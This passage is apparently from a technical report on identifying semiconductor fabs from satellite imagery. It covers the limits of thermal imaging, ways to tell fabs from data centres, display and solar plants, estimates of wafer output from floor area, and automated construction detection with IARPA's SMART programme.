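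A fab's roof is less informative in thermal imagery than one might expect, because the sun can heat it far more than the building does. Suppose the space below the roof is 25 K warmer than the air outside, and the roof lets through 0.25 W/m² for each degree of difference. About 6 W/m² escapes, which might warm the outer surface by 0.4 K. Midday sun can deliver 800 W/m² or more. On a summer afternoon, an empty warehouse with a dark roof could look much hotter than a working fab with a white one.

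The roof's material also changes how warm it looks. Painted surfaces give off infrared efficiently, while bare metal gives off little and mostly reflects the cold sky. A rough formula for the apparent temperature is

T_apparent⁴ = εT⁴ + (1 − ε)T_sky⁴

where ε, the emissivity, is the fraction of the maximum possible radiation that the surface gives off, and temperatures are in kelvins. Take two roofs at 300 K (27 °C) under a sky that radiates like a surface at 250 K. A painted roof with an emissivity of 0.9 looks like 296 K, or 23 °C. A bare metal roof with an emissivity of 0.3 looks like 268 K, or −5 °C. The 28 K difference has nothing to do with what is going on inside. Software can correct for emissivity, but only if it has the right value for each roof.

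Exhaust stacks can also be misleading. A wet scrubber cools the exhaust, which may leave the stack close to room temperature. In winter, the top of the stack might be warmer than the roof, and on a hot afternoon it might be cooler. Stacks for boilers, generators and solvent burners are hotter, but many other factories have boilers and generators.

Cooling equipment is a better target because it carries away most of the heat that the machines and fans produce. Consider a block of cooling towers that covers 1,000 m² and looks 10 K warmer than its surroundings. A Landsat thermal pixel, 100 m on a side, covers 10,000 m². If the whole block falls inside one pixel, it fills a tenth of the area and raises the reading by about

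(1,000 / 10,000) × 10 K = 1 K.

If the block straddles the corner of four pixels, the temperature of each rises by only about 0.25 K. At 3.5 m resolution, a pixel covers 12.25 m², so the block fills about 80 pixels and most of them show nearly the full 10 K. An analyst can see the block's shape and perhaps which end is running.

*HeatMat* (2026), a study that simulates city temperatures, reports that Landsat's surface temperatures are accurate to about 3 K, and less accurate in cities. A 1 K rise may still be detectable, because neighbouring pixels in one image share many of the same errors. But roofs, car parks and lawns commonly differ by several kelvins, so an analyst would need to see the same rise in many images, and preferably compare them with images from before the plant opened. Landsat's thermal files can also look more detailed than they are, because the supplier resamples them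 to 30 m pixels.

Night thermal images are usually better for this work because they avoid direct sunlight. However, water and thick concrete cool slowly, so the rainwater ponds at Clay could look warm at midnight even if they receive no heat from the fabs. Cooling equipment that is still warm on a freezing night is good evidence of a large, steady heat source indoors, since offices and ordinary warehouses need little cooling then.

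Steady heat through nights, weekends and holidays is consistent with a fab, whose fans and machines rarely stop, but it is equally consistent with a data centre. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) lists rooftop chillers, substations and cooling plant as the parts of a data centre that give off recognisable heat, and a fab has all three. Round-the-clock heat can help to rule out a building that closes at night, but it can't make the most important distinction, between a fab and a data centre.

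Cloud blocks thermal infrared but not radar. When cloud is present, a thermal sensor measures the temperature of the cloud top, so a cloudy pixel looks cooler than the ground beneath it, as *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026) notes. A thin cloud that the software fails to flag could make a working fab look idle.

### Published thermal tests

There appears to be no published thermal study of fabs. The closest large study is *Nowcasting Firms' Operating Activities from Satellite Data on Thermal Infrared Radiation* (Xue, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), which tracked 28,236 factories belonging to listed Chinese companies. The factories' infrared output fell after disruptions to their operations and predicted the companies' later sales growth, costs, investment, employment and profits. This is good evidence that heat follows activity across a large group of factories, but it doesn't establish that one image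 can show whether a particular factory is running or what it makes.

The most detailed comparison of thermal imagery with known operations is for a nuclear site in North Korea. *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, published by Beyond Parallel, a project of the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses 29 Landsat images taken between January 2022 and March 2024. The analysts adjusted the temperatures for season and compared them with United Nations reports, other images and interviews.

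Beyond Parallel lists eight months with strong heat patterns at the two reactors, which matches other evidence that they were operating. In seven other months the patterns were weak although at least one reactor was running, and in February 2023 there was no distinguishable pattern. So the method gave a strong signal in about half of the operating months. The analysts think the most likely reason is that Landsat isn't sensitive enough.

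The analysts found no strong pattern while the reactors were off, and conclude that a strong pattern makes operation likely. That seems reasonable, but the study describes only three interruptions in any detail, and even a method that gave false alarms 63 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of giving none in three. The analysts also saw a warm patch in the river in January 2022, which they attributed to sun-heated rocks and sand in shallow water rather than to discharge from a reactor.

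A large fab probably releases more heat than the older Yongbyon reactor, which produces roughly 20 to 25 megawatts. Intel's three fabs at Ocotillo would use an average of about 354 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which ends up as heat. But a fab may not look proportionally hotter in thermal imagery, because it spreads this heat over a large site and its cooling towers remove much of it by evaporating water, which leaves the visible surfaces only moderately warm.

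Yongbyon's centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium, is a closer comparison to a fab because it is also a large building full of electrical machines, but the results there were worse. Beyond Parallel found long periods when the heat readings from the plant and a nearby laboratory were ambiguous or contradicted what was known about their operation. Heat-absorbing roofs and the shape of the valley around the laboratory were part of the problem.

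Thermal tests on hotter plants may not carry over to fabs, because no part of a fab visible from outside is as hot as a cement kiln. *FusionNet* (2025) explains that thermal sensors can help monitor cement plants because of their extreme temperatures, but also reports that earlier thermal methods had trouble separating industrial sites from the surrounding land.

A Landsat image from HAQAST (2025), a NASA applied-science programme, shows a data centre site in Atlanta that is visibly warmer than its surroundings. Without a comparison with similar empty buildings, it isn't clear how much of that warmth came from computers and how much from sunlight on a large roof. *Data centers are so hot their 'heat island' effect is raising temperatures* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study that found warming up to six miles (about 10 km) from data centres. It is similarly unclear how much of this warming came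 from computers, because replacing fields with roofs and roads also warms the surface.

### Which sharp thermal satellites are working

SatVu, a British company, is the main seller of thermal images sharp enough to show individual pieces of equipment. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. HotSat-2 launched on 30 March 2026 and entered commercial service in June. In December, SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported the first pictures from HotSat-3. These show that the camera works, but not how often customers will be able to get an image.

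The company's plans for more satellites keep changing. SatVu (2026) mentioned eight at the launch of HotSat-2, while Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* (2026) reports a plan to complete ten by the end of 2029, which would give up to 20 chances a day to image a site. Until then, analysts can't count on frequent images.

Other new thermal satellites mostly have much larger pixels. The German company constellr has launched one for climate, resource and food monitoring (ESA, *HiVE's Sky-Bee-1*). Hydrosat launched its VanZyl-2, which focuses on farming and drought, in June 2025 (Oxford, 2025, *Muon Space Expands Earth Imaging Capabilities with Launch of Hydrosat Thermal Mission*). Hydrosat also has a programme for sharper images, but *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (Faleti, 2026) describes it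 as still to be developed.

Sharper thermal images do help. Landsat couldn't separate the two reactors at Yongbyon, but SatVu's *Use case* reports that HotSat-1 showed heat from each, as well as warm water leaving a pumping station. The company's best example so far is in *Hot or Not* (2026), which describes how its partner AllSource Analysis compared two HotSat-2 images of one production unit at a Texas plant that liquefies natural gas. The unit gave off no noticeable heat on 3 May 2026, but its turbine exhausts and air coolers were warm on 9 July. The analysts matched each warm spot to a known piece of equipment, which is much more convincing than a general glow.

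Still, the plant and its layout were already known, and gas turbine exhaust is far hotter than anything likely to come out of a scrubber. Other claims have less evidence. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) says that a gas plant in Australia was running at 50 per cent of capacity, but gives no independent production figure or margin of error. The company has also advertised monitoring of data centres "regardless of weather", but thermal cameras cannot image a site through cloud.

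Buyers should also check when an image was taken. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released an image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas and said it showed "near-real-time activity". Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from HotSat-1, which had stopped working two years earlier.

For a fab, HotSat-2's midnight images are a better choice than its daytime ones. The World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* database lists an orbit that crosses the equator at noon, so the satellite takes daytime images when the sun is heating roofs strongly and night images around midnight. Its camera also works at shorter infrared wavelengths than Landsat's, where reflected sunlight can add to the daytime signal.

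### In what order to buy images

Free archived images are the first source to check. Sentinel-2 images go back to 2015, which covers the construction of most recent fabs, and Landsat images go back decades further in less detail. An analyst can use them to find when the ground was cleared and when the roof was finished. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* includes free Sentinel images that track the growth of large data centres in this way.

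The next choice is frequent imagery at about 3 m resolution, limited to the relevant months. If Sentinel-2 shows bare foundations in March and a finished roof in November, a few clear images from between those dates can narrow down when the slab was exposed.

The analyst can then pay for one sharp image. Krawec calls this sequence tipping and cueing, in which cheap, coarse imagery provides the tip that the analyst uses to decide where and when to get an expensive image. Before ordering a new image of a fab, it is worth searching the archives for a sharp one from the open-slab period. If there isn't one, a new 0.3 m image of the finished site should show the exhaust equipment and the gas yard. A moderately tilted view will also show the walls.

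Analysts should order radar or thermal imagery last, and only to answer a stated question. Radar is useful for checking whether steel has gone up during the rainy season, and thermal imagery for checking whether the cooling plant is running six months after the roof closed. The analyst should order at least two clear night thermal images and compare the site with a warehouse or another plain building in the same scene. SatVu's *Unlocking the operational reality of industrial assets* (2025) gives a scene size of about 4 by 4 km, which is often large enough to include one. If the analyst still doesn't know whether the site is a fab, a second sharp optical image from another angle is usually a better use of the money.

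## Telling a fab from warehouses, data centres, display plants and solar factories

A sharp image can usually rule out a warehouse or a data centre, because neither uses chemicals on an industrial scale. A solar-cell factory is harder to rule out, and a display plant is hardest, because it makes transistors by much the same methods as a fab. There appears to be no published test in which analysts sorted a mixed set of these buildings, so how often each clue works is unknown. The clues for solar, battery and drug factories are the least certain, because they come mostly from general knowledge of how those factories work rather than measurements of real sites.

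### Warehouses

A warehouse needs little more than floor space and doors. Goods arrive and leave by lorry, so it often has loading docks along one or both long walls. A fab has far fewer docks for its size.

A long row of docks with little utility equipment around it is the clearest sign of a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists similarly advises people looking for data centres that a building with a large footprint and only lorries or loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. A 400 m wall has room for about 100 dock doors spaced 4 m apart. A parked trailer is roughly 16 m long and 2.6 m wide, so at 3 m resolution it is about five pixels long and less than one wide. A full row of trailers may show up as a pale band, but counting docks takes a resolution of about 0.5 m.

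Some warehouses don't fit this description. A cold store has refrigeration equipment with fans, often on the roof, and an automated warehouse can be 40 m tall with few docks. Dismissing an unfinished fab as a warehouse is a more serious mistake than taking one of these warehouses for a fab. Until its scrubbers, tanks and cooling towers arrive, a fab looks like a large closed box with lorries outside. If the building is less than about two years old, a second image six months later can help. By then a working warehouse should have trailers at its docks, while a fab still being fitted out will probably have new equipment around it.

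### Data centres

Data centres and fabs both need substations, cooling equipment and backup power because both can draw hundreds of megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an Epoch AI estimate of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, the AI company xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Intel's three fabs at Ocotillo fall within that range. Unlike a fab, a data centre has no process chemicals, since it takes in electricity and gives it off as heat.

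The data centre column below follows the Federation's list of features, which applies to images with pixels of 0.5 m or smaller. The Federation treats these features as guidelines because designs vary between companies and countries.

| Feature | Typical data centre | Typical fab |
|---|---|---|
| Main building | Large halls with flat or gently sloping roofs, often white or pale | A tall block, often with ducts and stacks on the roof |
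| Backup generators | Many thin rectangles without fans, evenly spaced in rows beside the halls | Often inside a utility building |
| Cooling | Towers with a few large fans each, or rows of boxy chillers with many small fans | Mostly towers, grouped on or near a utility building |
| Grid power | Yards with transformers and steel frames, or an indoor substation in some hot countries | Much the same |
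| On-site power plant | Sometimes gas turbines, in rows with round stacks | Uncommon |
| Process exhaust | None | Ducts, scrubbers and groups of stacks |
| Gases and chemicals | Mainly generator fuel | Gas tanks, columns or pipelines, and several chemical stores |

Of these, process exhaust separates the two best. The others can be hidden or absent at a real fab, as they largely are at a Beijing site owned by CXMT, a Chinese memory chip maker. CEEDI, the engineering design institute that prepared the site's environmental report, describes 31 diesel generators of 2 megawatts each on the third floor of the utility building, with their fuel in buried tanks. The chillers are also indoors. Bulk gases are piped in from another company's plant, so the site may have no gas yard. The city supplies power over 46 dedicated circuits at only 10 kilovolts, so there may be no large transformer yard either.

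The exhaust stacks are much easier to see. The first of CXMT's two production buildings has 31, counting spares, with one for each of its 23 acid scrubbers, four for alkaline exhaust and four for solvent exhaust. They reach 51 to 52 m above the ground, about 13 m above the roof of the 38.6 m building. With the sun 40° above the horizon, each stack would cast a shadow about 15 m long across the roof, or 50 pixels at a ground sample distance of 0.3 m. The shadows are therefore easier to count than the stacks themselves.

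Footprint doesn't distinguish a fab from a data centre. The data centre at Ajman covers 100,000 m², nearly three times the area of CXMT's first production building but slightly less than that of one of the fabs planned for Clay. A building's exterior can also be misleading, since xAI put its Colossus data centre in a former appliance factory.

Gas turbines are the main exception to the exhaust rule. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs showed 35 of them at Colossus in April 2025, and 12 were visible in a satellite image that October. Their round exhaust stacks could be mistaken for a fab's. But turbines stand on the ground in rows, all facing the same way, with square air filters beside them, while a fab's stacks connect by ducts to the production building.

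The Federation warns that equipment near a data centre may belong to somebody else, so scrubbers across the fence are weak evidence of a fab unless ducts connect them to the building. A lack of visible chillers isn't evidence of a fab either, because some Amazon data centres may show no clear cooling equipment.

### Solar-cell factories

Most solar cells, like most chips, start as silicon wafers. The factory roughens the wafer's surface with an alkali so that it reflects less light, adds phosphorus or boron in a furnace, and coats the wafer with a film made from silane and ammonia. It then prints thin metal lines on the surface and heats the wafer to bond them. The process has perhaps a dozen main steps, compared with hundreds for an advanced chip.

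A solar factory can look like a fab from outside because it also needs scrubbers, a silane store, nitrogen tanks and treatment for acid and fluoride wastewater. But solar cells can be made with much less precision. Their printed lines are tens of micrometres wide, around a thousand times the width of the finest features on an advanced chip. A floor that moves by a tenth of a micrometre does no harm, and neither do most of the particles that would ruin a chip. The air has to be cleaner than in an ordinary factory, but the building doesn't need a fab's deep air spaces, subfab or waffle slab.

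A solar factory's machines can stand on an ordinary ground slab, while most large fabs have a raised production floor on a dense grid of thick columns. An archived construction image is the best way to see this difference. Without one, the analyst can measure the building's height. A single-storey solar factory might be 10 to 15 m tall, compared with about 21 m for a fairly low fab and around 40 m for many large ones. Both tests can fail, because a solar company may stack its production on two or more floors where land is expensive, and a fab with its subfab in a basement may be unusually low.

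Freight also helps to tell a solar factory from a fab. A factory making 5 gigawatts of cells a year, each 182 mm square and producing 8 watts, makes about 52 million cells a month. At 0.14 mm thick, these weigh about 560 tonnes, over 40 times as much as 100,000 chip wafers. If the site also assembles the cells into panels, the glass and metal frames add far more weight. At 580 watts and 30 kg per panel, the finished panels would fill about 35 lorries a day, each carrying 20 tonnes, and a similar weight of materials would have to come in. Chemical exhaust together with warehouse-like rows of docks therefore points towards a solar factory that also makes panels. A factory that makes only cells has less freight and is easier to confuse with a fab.

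The factory built for SolarCity in Buffalo, New York, where Panasonic made solar cells until 2020, has a floor area of about 1.2 million square feet (111,500 m²). Each fab planned for Clay, in the same state, has a footprint of that size, so a rough measurement of the roofs might not separate the two. But a Clay fab would have several levels and rise to 45 m, so its total floor area would be several times larger.

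### Display plants

A display plant builds transistors on sheets of glass to switch the screen's pixels on and off. Like a fab, it repeats a cycle of deposition, lithography and etching, and needs a cleanroom, silane, acids, solvents and ultrapure water. A display's patterns are usually micrometres wide, much coarser than an advanced chip's, and it has far fewer layers. Even so, 京东方创元, a subsidiary of the Chinese display maker BOE, describes the equipment at its Beijing plant as extremely sensitive to small vibrations. Heavy floors therefore help to rule out a solar factory but are only weak evidence against a display plant.

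The material moving through the building is very different. A 300 mm wafer has an area of

π × 0.15² ≈ 0.071 m².

The largest commercial glass sheets, known as Generation 10.5, measure 2.94 by 3.37 m, according to Novus Light's *Corning Opens Worlds Largest LCD Glass Substrate Facility in China*. Each has an area of

2.94 × 3.37 ≈ 9.91 m²,

or about 140 times that of a wafer. Many plants use smaller sheets. 京东方创元 uses Generation 6 glass in Beijing, and TCL CSOT (2025), another Chinese display maker, chose a size called Generation 8.6 for its new t8 plant in Guangzhou.

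| Material | Dimensions | Area | Equivalent in 300 mm wafers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chip wafer | 0.3 m across | 0.071 m² | 1 |
| Generation 6 glass | 1.5 × 1.85 m | 2.78 m² | 39 |
| Generation 8.6 glass | 2.29 × 2.62 m | 6.00 m² | 85 |
| Generation 10.5 glass | 2.94 × 3.37 m | 9.91 m² | 140 |

Display plants process large glass sheets, so they need larger machines than fabs do, with wider spaces between them. Rotating a Generation 10.5 sheet while it lies flat takes a clear circle about 4.5 m across, the length of the sheet's diagonal. This favours long halls with wide aisles. The sheet has about 140 times the area of a 300 mm wafer, but a display plant isn't 140 times the size of a fab, because each sheet goes through far fewer steps than a wafer does.

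The CXMT and BOE Chuangyuan (京东方创元) plants make a good comparison because they are only about 8 km apart in the same Beijing development area. The figures come from CEEDI and BOE Chuangyuan.

| | CXMT fab | BOE display plant |
|---|---|---|
| Site area | 227,700 m² | 420,600 m² |
| Total floor area | 593,800 m² | 607,100 m² |
| Main production buildings | Two, covering 37,700 and 35,800 m², both 38.6 m tall | One, at most 45 m tall |
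| Planned monthly input | 70,000 wafers, or about 4,950 m² | 50,000 glass sheets, or about 138,800 m² |
| Silane | Separate building | Separate building |
| Main process stacks, including spares | 39 for acids, 8 for alkalis, 8 for solvents | One each for acids, alkalis, solvents and special gases |

Size and height would not distinguish the display plant from CXMT's fab. The display plant has only 2 per cent more floor area, but it was designed to process 28 times the area of material. Its floor area includes four ten-storey dormitories, so its production space may well be smaller than the fab's.

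The number of stacks might distinguish a fab from a display plant. CXMT has dozens and the display plant has four main ones, a difference an analyst could see in 0.3 m imagery. This difference may not hold elsewhere, because a company can send its exhaust through many small stacks or a few large ones. Analysts would have to count the stacks at many more fabs and display plants before using this as a rule.

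For the largest display plants, a glass factory next door is a better clue, because the glass sheets are hard to transport. BOE designed its Generation 10.5 line in Hefei for 120,000 sheets a month (BOE, 2017). If the glass is 0.5 mm thick, each sheet weighs about 12 kg and the monthly total is about 1,400 tonnes, or roughly double that with the second sheet that LCD panels need for the colour filter. The doubled weight would fill only about five lorries a day, but a sheet is too wide to lie flat in an ordinary shipping container, which is about 2.35 m wide inside, and too tall to stand upright in one.

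*Gen-10 Fabs Will Create Upheaval in the Display Market*, published by Information Display, reports wide agreement that Generation 10 display plants need a glassworks on the same site. At Hefei, Corning built one beside BOE's plant. A semiconductor fab doesn't need a glassworks nearby. Glass furnaces run at well over 1,000 °C, so the works should have hot stacks and may stand out in a thermal image.

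This clue fails for plants that use smaller glass, because the sheets can lie flat in a container. Generation 8.6 sheets are only just narrow enough, and Generation 6 sheets fit easily. 京东方创元 lists the Beijing plant's neighbours as two car factories, an industrial park under construction and an empty plot, with no glassworks. An analyst can therefore use a glassworks as evidence for a display plant, but shouldn't use its absence as evidence for a fab.

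Construction images also don't help much in telling a display plant from a fab. OLED-Info's *TCL CSOT* reports that builders finished the main structure of the t8 display plant in 151 days, then started on the cleanrooms, power and production equipment. Fabs are built in the same order, and their unfinished structures may be visible for a similar time.

Permits can often identify a factory when satellite images are inconclusive. CEEDI lists separate treatment systems at CXMT for wastewater from polishing and wastewater containing copper, both typical of chipmaking. For BOE's display line, 京东方创元 lists wastewater from colour filters, and waste that includes glass, backlights and polarising film. One such entry can be stronger evidence than another satellite image. Project names are less reliable, since the official name of BOE's line includes "semiconductor".

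### Battery, drug and packaging plants

A battery factory coats long strips of metal foil with a paste, dries them in ovens, and cuts and assembles them into cells. Moisture spoils many of the materials, so parts of the factory need very dry air. That takes a lot of air-handling equipment, which can look like a fab's. The buildings tend to be long and fairly low to fit the coating lines and ovens, and they need many truck docks for the heavy materials. The factory has little need for silane or rows of acid scrubbers. If it recovers solvent from the drying ovens, though, an analyst can mistake the recovery equipment's large ducts and stacks for a fab's.

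Like fabs, drug factories have cleanrooms, purified water and solvent stores. But they often make medicines in batches in several medium-sized buildings, and they rarely need their own air-separation column. The best signs of a drug factory are modest power equipment and a scattered layout. A large biotechnology plant with one main building, a utility block and few docks could still be mistaken for a small or old fab.

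Packaging plants receive finished wafers, cut them into chips, connect the chips to a base and seal them. An ordinary packaging plant uses much less gas and produces much less chemical exhaust than a fab, so a big, plain building owned by a chip company may be a packaging plant if it has no rows of scrubbers. Advanced packaging plants are harder to tell from fabs because their work can include lithography, etching and metal plating.

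The company's name may not show whether a site makes chips or packages them. TSMC expanded its advanced packaging in Chiayi and Tainan in 2025, and Tainan also has one of its largest fabs. Some sites both make and package chips. The Beijing chipmaker Yandong Microelectronics (燕东微电子) originally planned its site as a 200 mm wafer fab combined with a packaging and testing centre, according to its environmental report, *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2021). An analyst who finds a fab there would still have to work out which parts of the site make chips.

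### A decision table

An analyst can work through these questions in order. The first two usually require only a sharp image of the finished site, while the others may require archived images or documents.

| Question | If yes | If no | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do truck docks line a long wall, with little utility equipment nearby? | Probably a warehouse | Go to question 2 | Cold stores, automated warehouses, unfinished fabs |
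| 2. Do ducts lead from the main building to scrubbers and several stacks? | Go to question 3 | Probably a data centre if there are rows of generators or chillers; otherwise check the building's age | Gas turbines, stacks behind a roof wall |
| 3. Does the production floor stand on a dense grid of columns or, failing that, is the building over 20 m tall? | Go to question 4 | More likely a solar, battery or drug factory | Multi-storey solar factories, fabs with basements |
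| 4. Is there a glassworks next door? | Probably a large display plant | Go to question 5 | Display plants that use smaller glass |
| 5. Do permits or company documents mention chip wafers, wafer polishing or copper wastewater? | Probably a fab | A display plant if they mention glass sheets or colour filters; otherwise "fab or display plant" | Advanced packaging |

"Fab or display plant" is a useful result because it rules out most of the large buildings in an industrial district and helps whoever checks the site next decide which documents to look for. Choosing "fab" only because the image is sharp would make the identification seem more certain than it is.

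### Advanced or older chips, logic or memory

Once the analyst has identified a fab, people will want to know what it makes. Logic chips do calculations and memory chips store data. Companies label each process generation with a name such as 28 nm or 5 nm. A smaller number generally means a more advanced process, though the labels no longer match one particular dimension on the chip.

A fab's building reveals little about how advanced its process is. CXMT's memory fab, which CEEDI describes as making products at 17 to 15 nm, is 38.6 m tall. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, planned a site in Shanghai's Lingang district for 28 nm and older processes, according to Dou (2021), *SMIC to Build USD8.9 Billion Fab in Shanghai Amid Global Chip Shortage*. The site plan in 临港新片区管委会's *规划设计方案调整公示（第四次）*, an April 2026 notice from the district authorities, shows most of the large buildings there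 at about 35 to 45 m, similar to CXMT's fab despite the older processes.

Shape is no better as a clue. Coordinates on the Lingang plan suggest that two of the four fab buildings measure about 192 by 211 m and 222 by 221 m. Both are almost square, whereas Charlton gave length-to-width ratios of 1.8 to 3 for fabs of the 1990s, so shape alone isn't enough to rule out a building as a fab.

Cleanroom size doesn't separate logic from memory either. TSMC's Fab 22 in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, makes some of the most advanced logic chips. SemiWiki reports that it would have 280,000 m² of cleanroom in five phases, an average of 56,000 m² per phase. Each of Micron's memory fabs at Clay would have almost the same area, 55,700 m². The owner's name is much better evidence, since Micron and CXMT make memory and TSMC mainly makes logic.

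Satellite images mostly don't show a fab's process generation, which depends on the machines, materials and settings indoors. A new generation may need more etching or deposition, but the fab still uses nitrogen, acids, solvents and pure water. EUV machines use more electricity and hydrogen than older lithography machines, so an unusually large hydrogen supply would be evidence of an advanced fab, but weak evidence because other machines use hydrogen too. A fab can also make fairly advanced chips without EUV. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips, although export controls block sales of EUV machines to China.

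Owners can also change the process without changing the building much. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC was building or converting nine fab phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. Yandong planned to put a line for 300 mm wafers into empty space inside its existing 200 mm fab. 燕东微电子 lists six new exhaust stacks on the roof, each reaching 35 m above the ground. A careful analyst might notice the stacks in a sharp image but could not tell that they served a line for larger wafers.

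Links between buildings can matter more than the buildings themselves. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, with an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One fab makes advanced chips and is on the US export blacklist, while the other officially runs only older processes and can import more equipment. Patel and colleagues argue that the two work as one fab. They found similar pairs elsewhere in China. In one, a company was building a cleanroom across the street from a blacklisted maker of advanced chips.

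A satellite image can show the bridge and the short distance between the buildings, but not which wafers cross, so it supports the suspicion without proving it. An analyst who sees such a bridge should treat the buildings as one possible production line and not assume that both use the process their owners declare.

Even with full access to company announcements, an analyst could also put a fab in the wrong generation, because declared process names can be misleading. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT renamed a memory process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm, without changing the process itself, after the United States set its export limit at 18 nm.

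### Estimating monthly output

The simplest estimate of a fab's output from its floor area is

W = A × d

where W is the number of wafers a month, A is the cleanroom area and d is the number of wafers that each square metre supports in a month. The difficulty is choosing d. For its Fab 18 in Tainan, TSMC (2018) planned more than 160,000 m² of cleanroom and more than a million wafers a year, which gives

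d ≈ 1,000,000 / 12 / 160,000 ≈ 0.52.

The values for other fabs are very different. CEEDI doesn't state CXMT's cleanroom area, but the main cleanroom is on one floor, so the building's footprint is an upper limit on its area.

| Fab | Planned wafers per month | Area used | Wafers per m² per month |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| TSMC Fab 18 | Over 83,000 | Over 160,000 m² of cleanroom | About 0.52 |
| CXMT, first building | 40,000 | 37,669 m² footprint | 1.06 |
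| CXMT, second building | 30,000 | 35,821 m² footprint | 0.84 |
| Yandong, 300 mm line | 40,000 | 4,385 m² of core cleanroom | 9.1 |

If CXMT's cleanrooms fill only half the footprint, as Micron's would, its two values double to about 2.1 and 1.7. Yandong's value is implausibly high. 燕东微电子 lists another 3,509 m² of clean space on the ground floor, but including it only lowers the value to 5.1. The line probably also uses other parts of the existing fab, so its value shouldn't set the upper end of the range.

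The Lingang site gives a rough figure for monthly wafers per square metre on older processes. If all four fab buildings are as large on average as the two whose coordinates appear on the plan, they cover about 179,000 m². The 100,000 wafers a month in Dou's report would then be about 0.56 wafers a month per square metre of footprint, or 1.1 per square metre of cleanroom if the cleanroom area is half the footprint. SMIC has changed its plans since 2021, so this figure is only a check on whether the other values are reasonable.

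A range of 0.5 to 2.1 therefore seems fair for a first estimate. One of Micron's planned fabs at Clay, with 55,700 m² of cleanroom, would process between

55,700 × 0.52 ≈ 29,000 and 55,700 × 2.1 ≈ 117,000 wafers a month.

The upper figure is four times the lower one. TSMC sorts its fabs into three size classes, of about 10,000, about 25,000 and more than 100,000 wafers a month. The estimate for Clay ranges from just above the 25,000-wafer class into the largest class.

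Much of the spread comes from the number of steps each wafer needs. A cleanroom whose machines can carry out 30 million wafer-steps a month could finish 60,000 wafers that need 500 steps each, or 30,000 that need 1,000. An analyst who knows only the floor area can't tell these cases apart. They would need to know the process to estimate output well, or have production figures to infer the process.

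Estimating wafer output from a building's footprint leaves a substantial error even when the process is known. CXMT planned the same generation of memory chips for both its buildings, but the first would process about 27 per cent more wafers per square metre of footprint. Water use doesn't remove the error, because wastewater per wafer can differ nearly fivefold between fabs. CEEDI gives 10.83 m³ per wafer for CXMT, while 燕东微电子 gives 2.31 m³ for Yandong's new line.

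The cleanroom area is uncertain too, because a satellite image shows only the roof. An analyst can't measure basements once the building is finished. In the latest revision of SMIC's Lingang plan, the underground floor area of the new buildings rose from 10,854 to 141,145 m², while the Lin-gang Special Area Administration (临港新片区管委会) records a slight fall in the area above ground. The underground space may hold pumps, tanks or parked cars.

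All of these figures describe planned capacity. The roof looks the same if a fab has only half its machines or runs slowly because demand is weak. The estimate is most useful as a check on what an owner declares. If Micron declared 10,000 or 200,000 wafers a month for a full Clay fab, an inspector would have good reason to question the figure. If it declared 40,000 and the true figure was 80,000, the inspector could not detect the difference from the floor area.

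## Automated search and recognition

A computer can look for fabs by first finding large new construction anywhere in a territory, then identifying the kind of building on each site. Researchers have tested both steps on other facilities, with better results for the second. No published model appears to have been trained or tested on fabs.

### SMART, a programme for finding construction

The largest public effort on the first step is SMART (Space-based Machine Automated Recognition Technique), a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The programme's web page, IARPA's *SMART*, lists the satellite company BlackSky and two technology companies, Kitware and BlueHalo, as the three main contractors. Each contractor's software receives the boundary of a region, a period of several years and a catalogue of satellite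 images, and must return an outline of every construction site with its start and end dates.

*Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (Goldberg, Ratto et al., 2023) describes the dataset that the programme built to train and test this software. Each site must be larger than 8,000 m², or 80 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, counting the building and all the ground that construction disturbs. CXMT's site in Beijing is about 28 times as large, so the limit excludes no normal fab.

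The main part of the dataset covers more than 4,600 km² across 25 regions, from 2014 to 2021. It has 1,174 construction sites with detailed labels and 516 sites where something else changed, such as a new golf course, a field of solar panels or a car park with no building. Contractors can train on 17 of the regions, while the programme's testers withhold the other eight. A second, rougher set adds more than 28,500 sites in 84 regions.

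Construction in the main set lasted about two years on average, close to VerWey's worldwide average of 22 months for fabs, so a fab's construction time would be typical of a SMART site.

The labels divide each site's history into four phases: no activity, site preparation, active construction and post construction. The programme originally planned more phases, but annotators couldn't reliably tell them apart in the images they had. "Active construction" therefore covers the foundations, the subfab columns, the slab and the roof. A fab would probably count as "post construction" once its roof was closed, even if workers were still installing its machines.

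The annotators also had to find the sites. Many countries keep databases of construction projects, but the team found them incomplete, unreliable or closed to outsiders, so it searched old Google Earth images by eye. If an annotator missed a site, software's correct detection of it counts as a false alarm.

### How GeoWATCH searches

Kitware's system, GeoWATCH, is the easiest to follow because the company has published its code. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-pass search.

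The first pass uses images from Landsat, Sentinel-2 and the sharper WorldView satellites at a ground sample distance of 10 m. For each satellite system, the software combines each year's images into one picture by taking their median. A neural network then scores every pixel in each picture for how likely it is to show construction.

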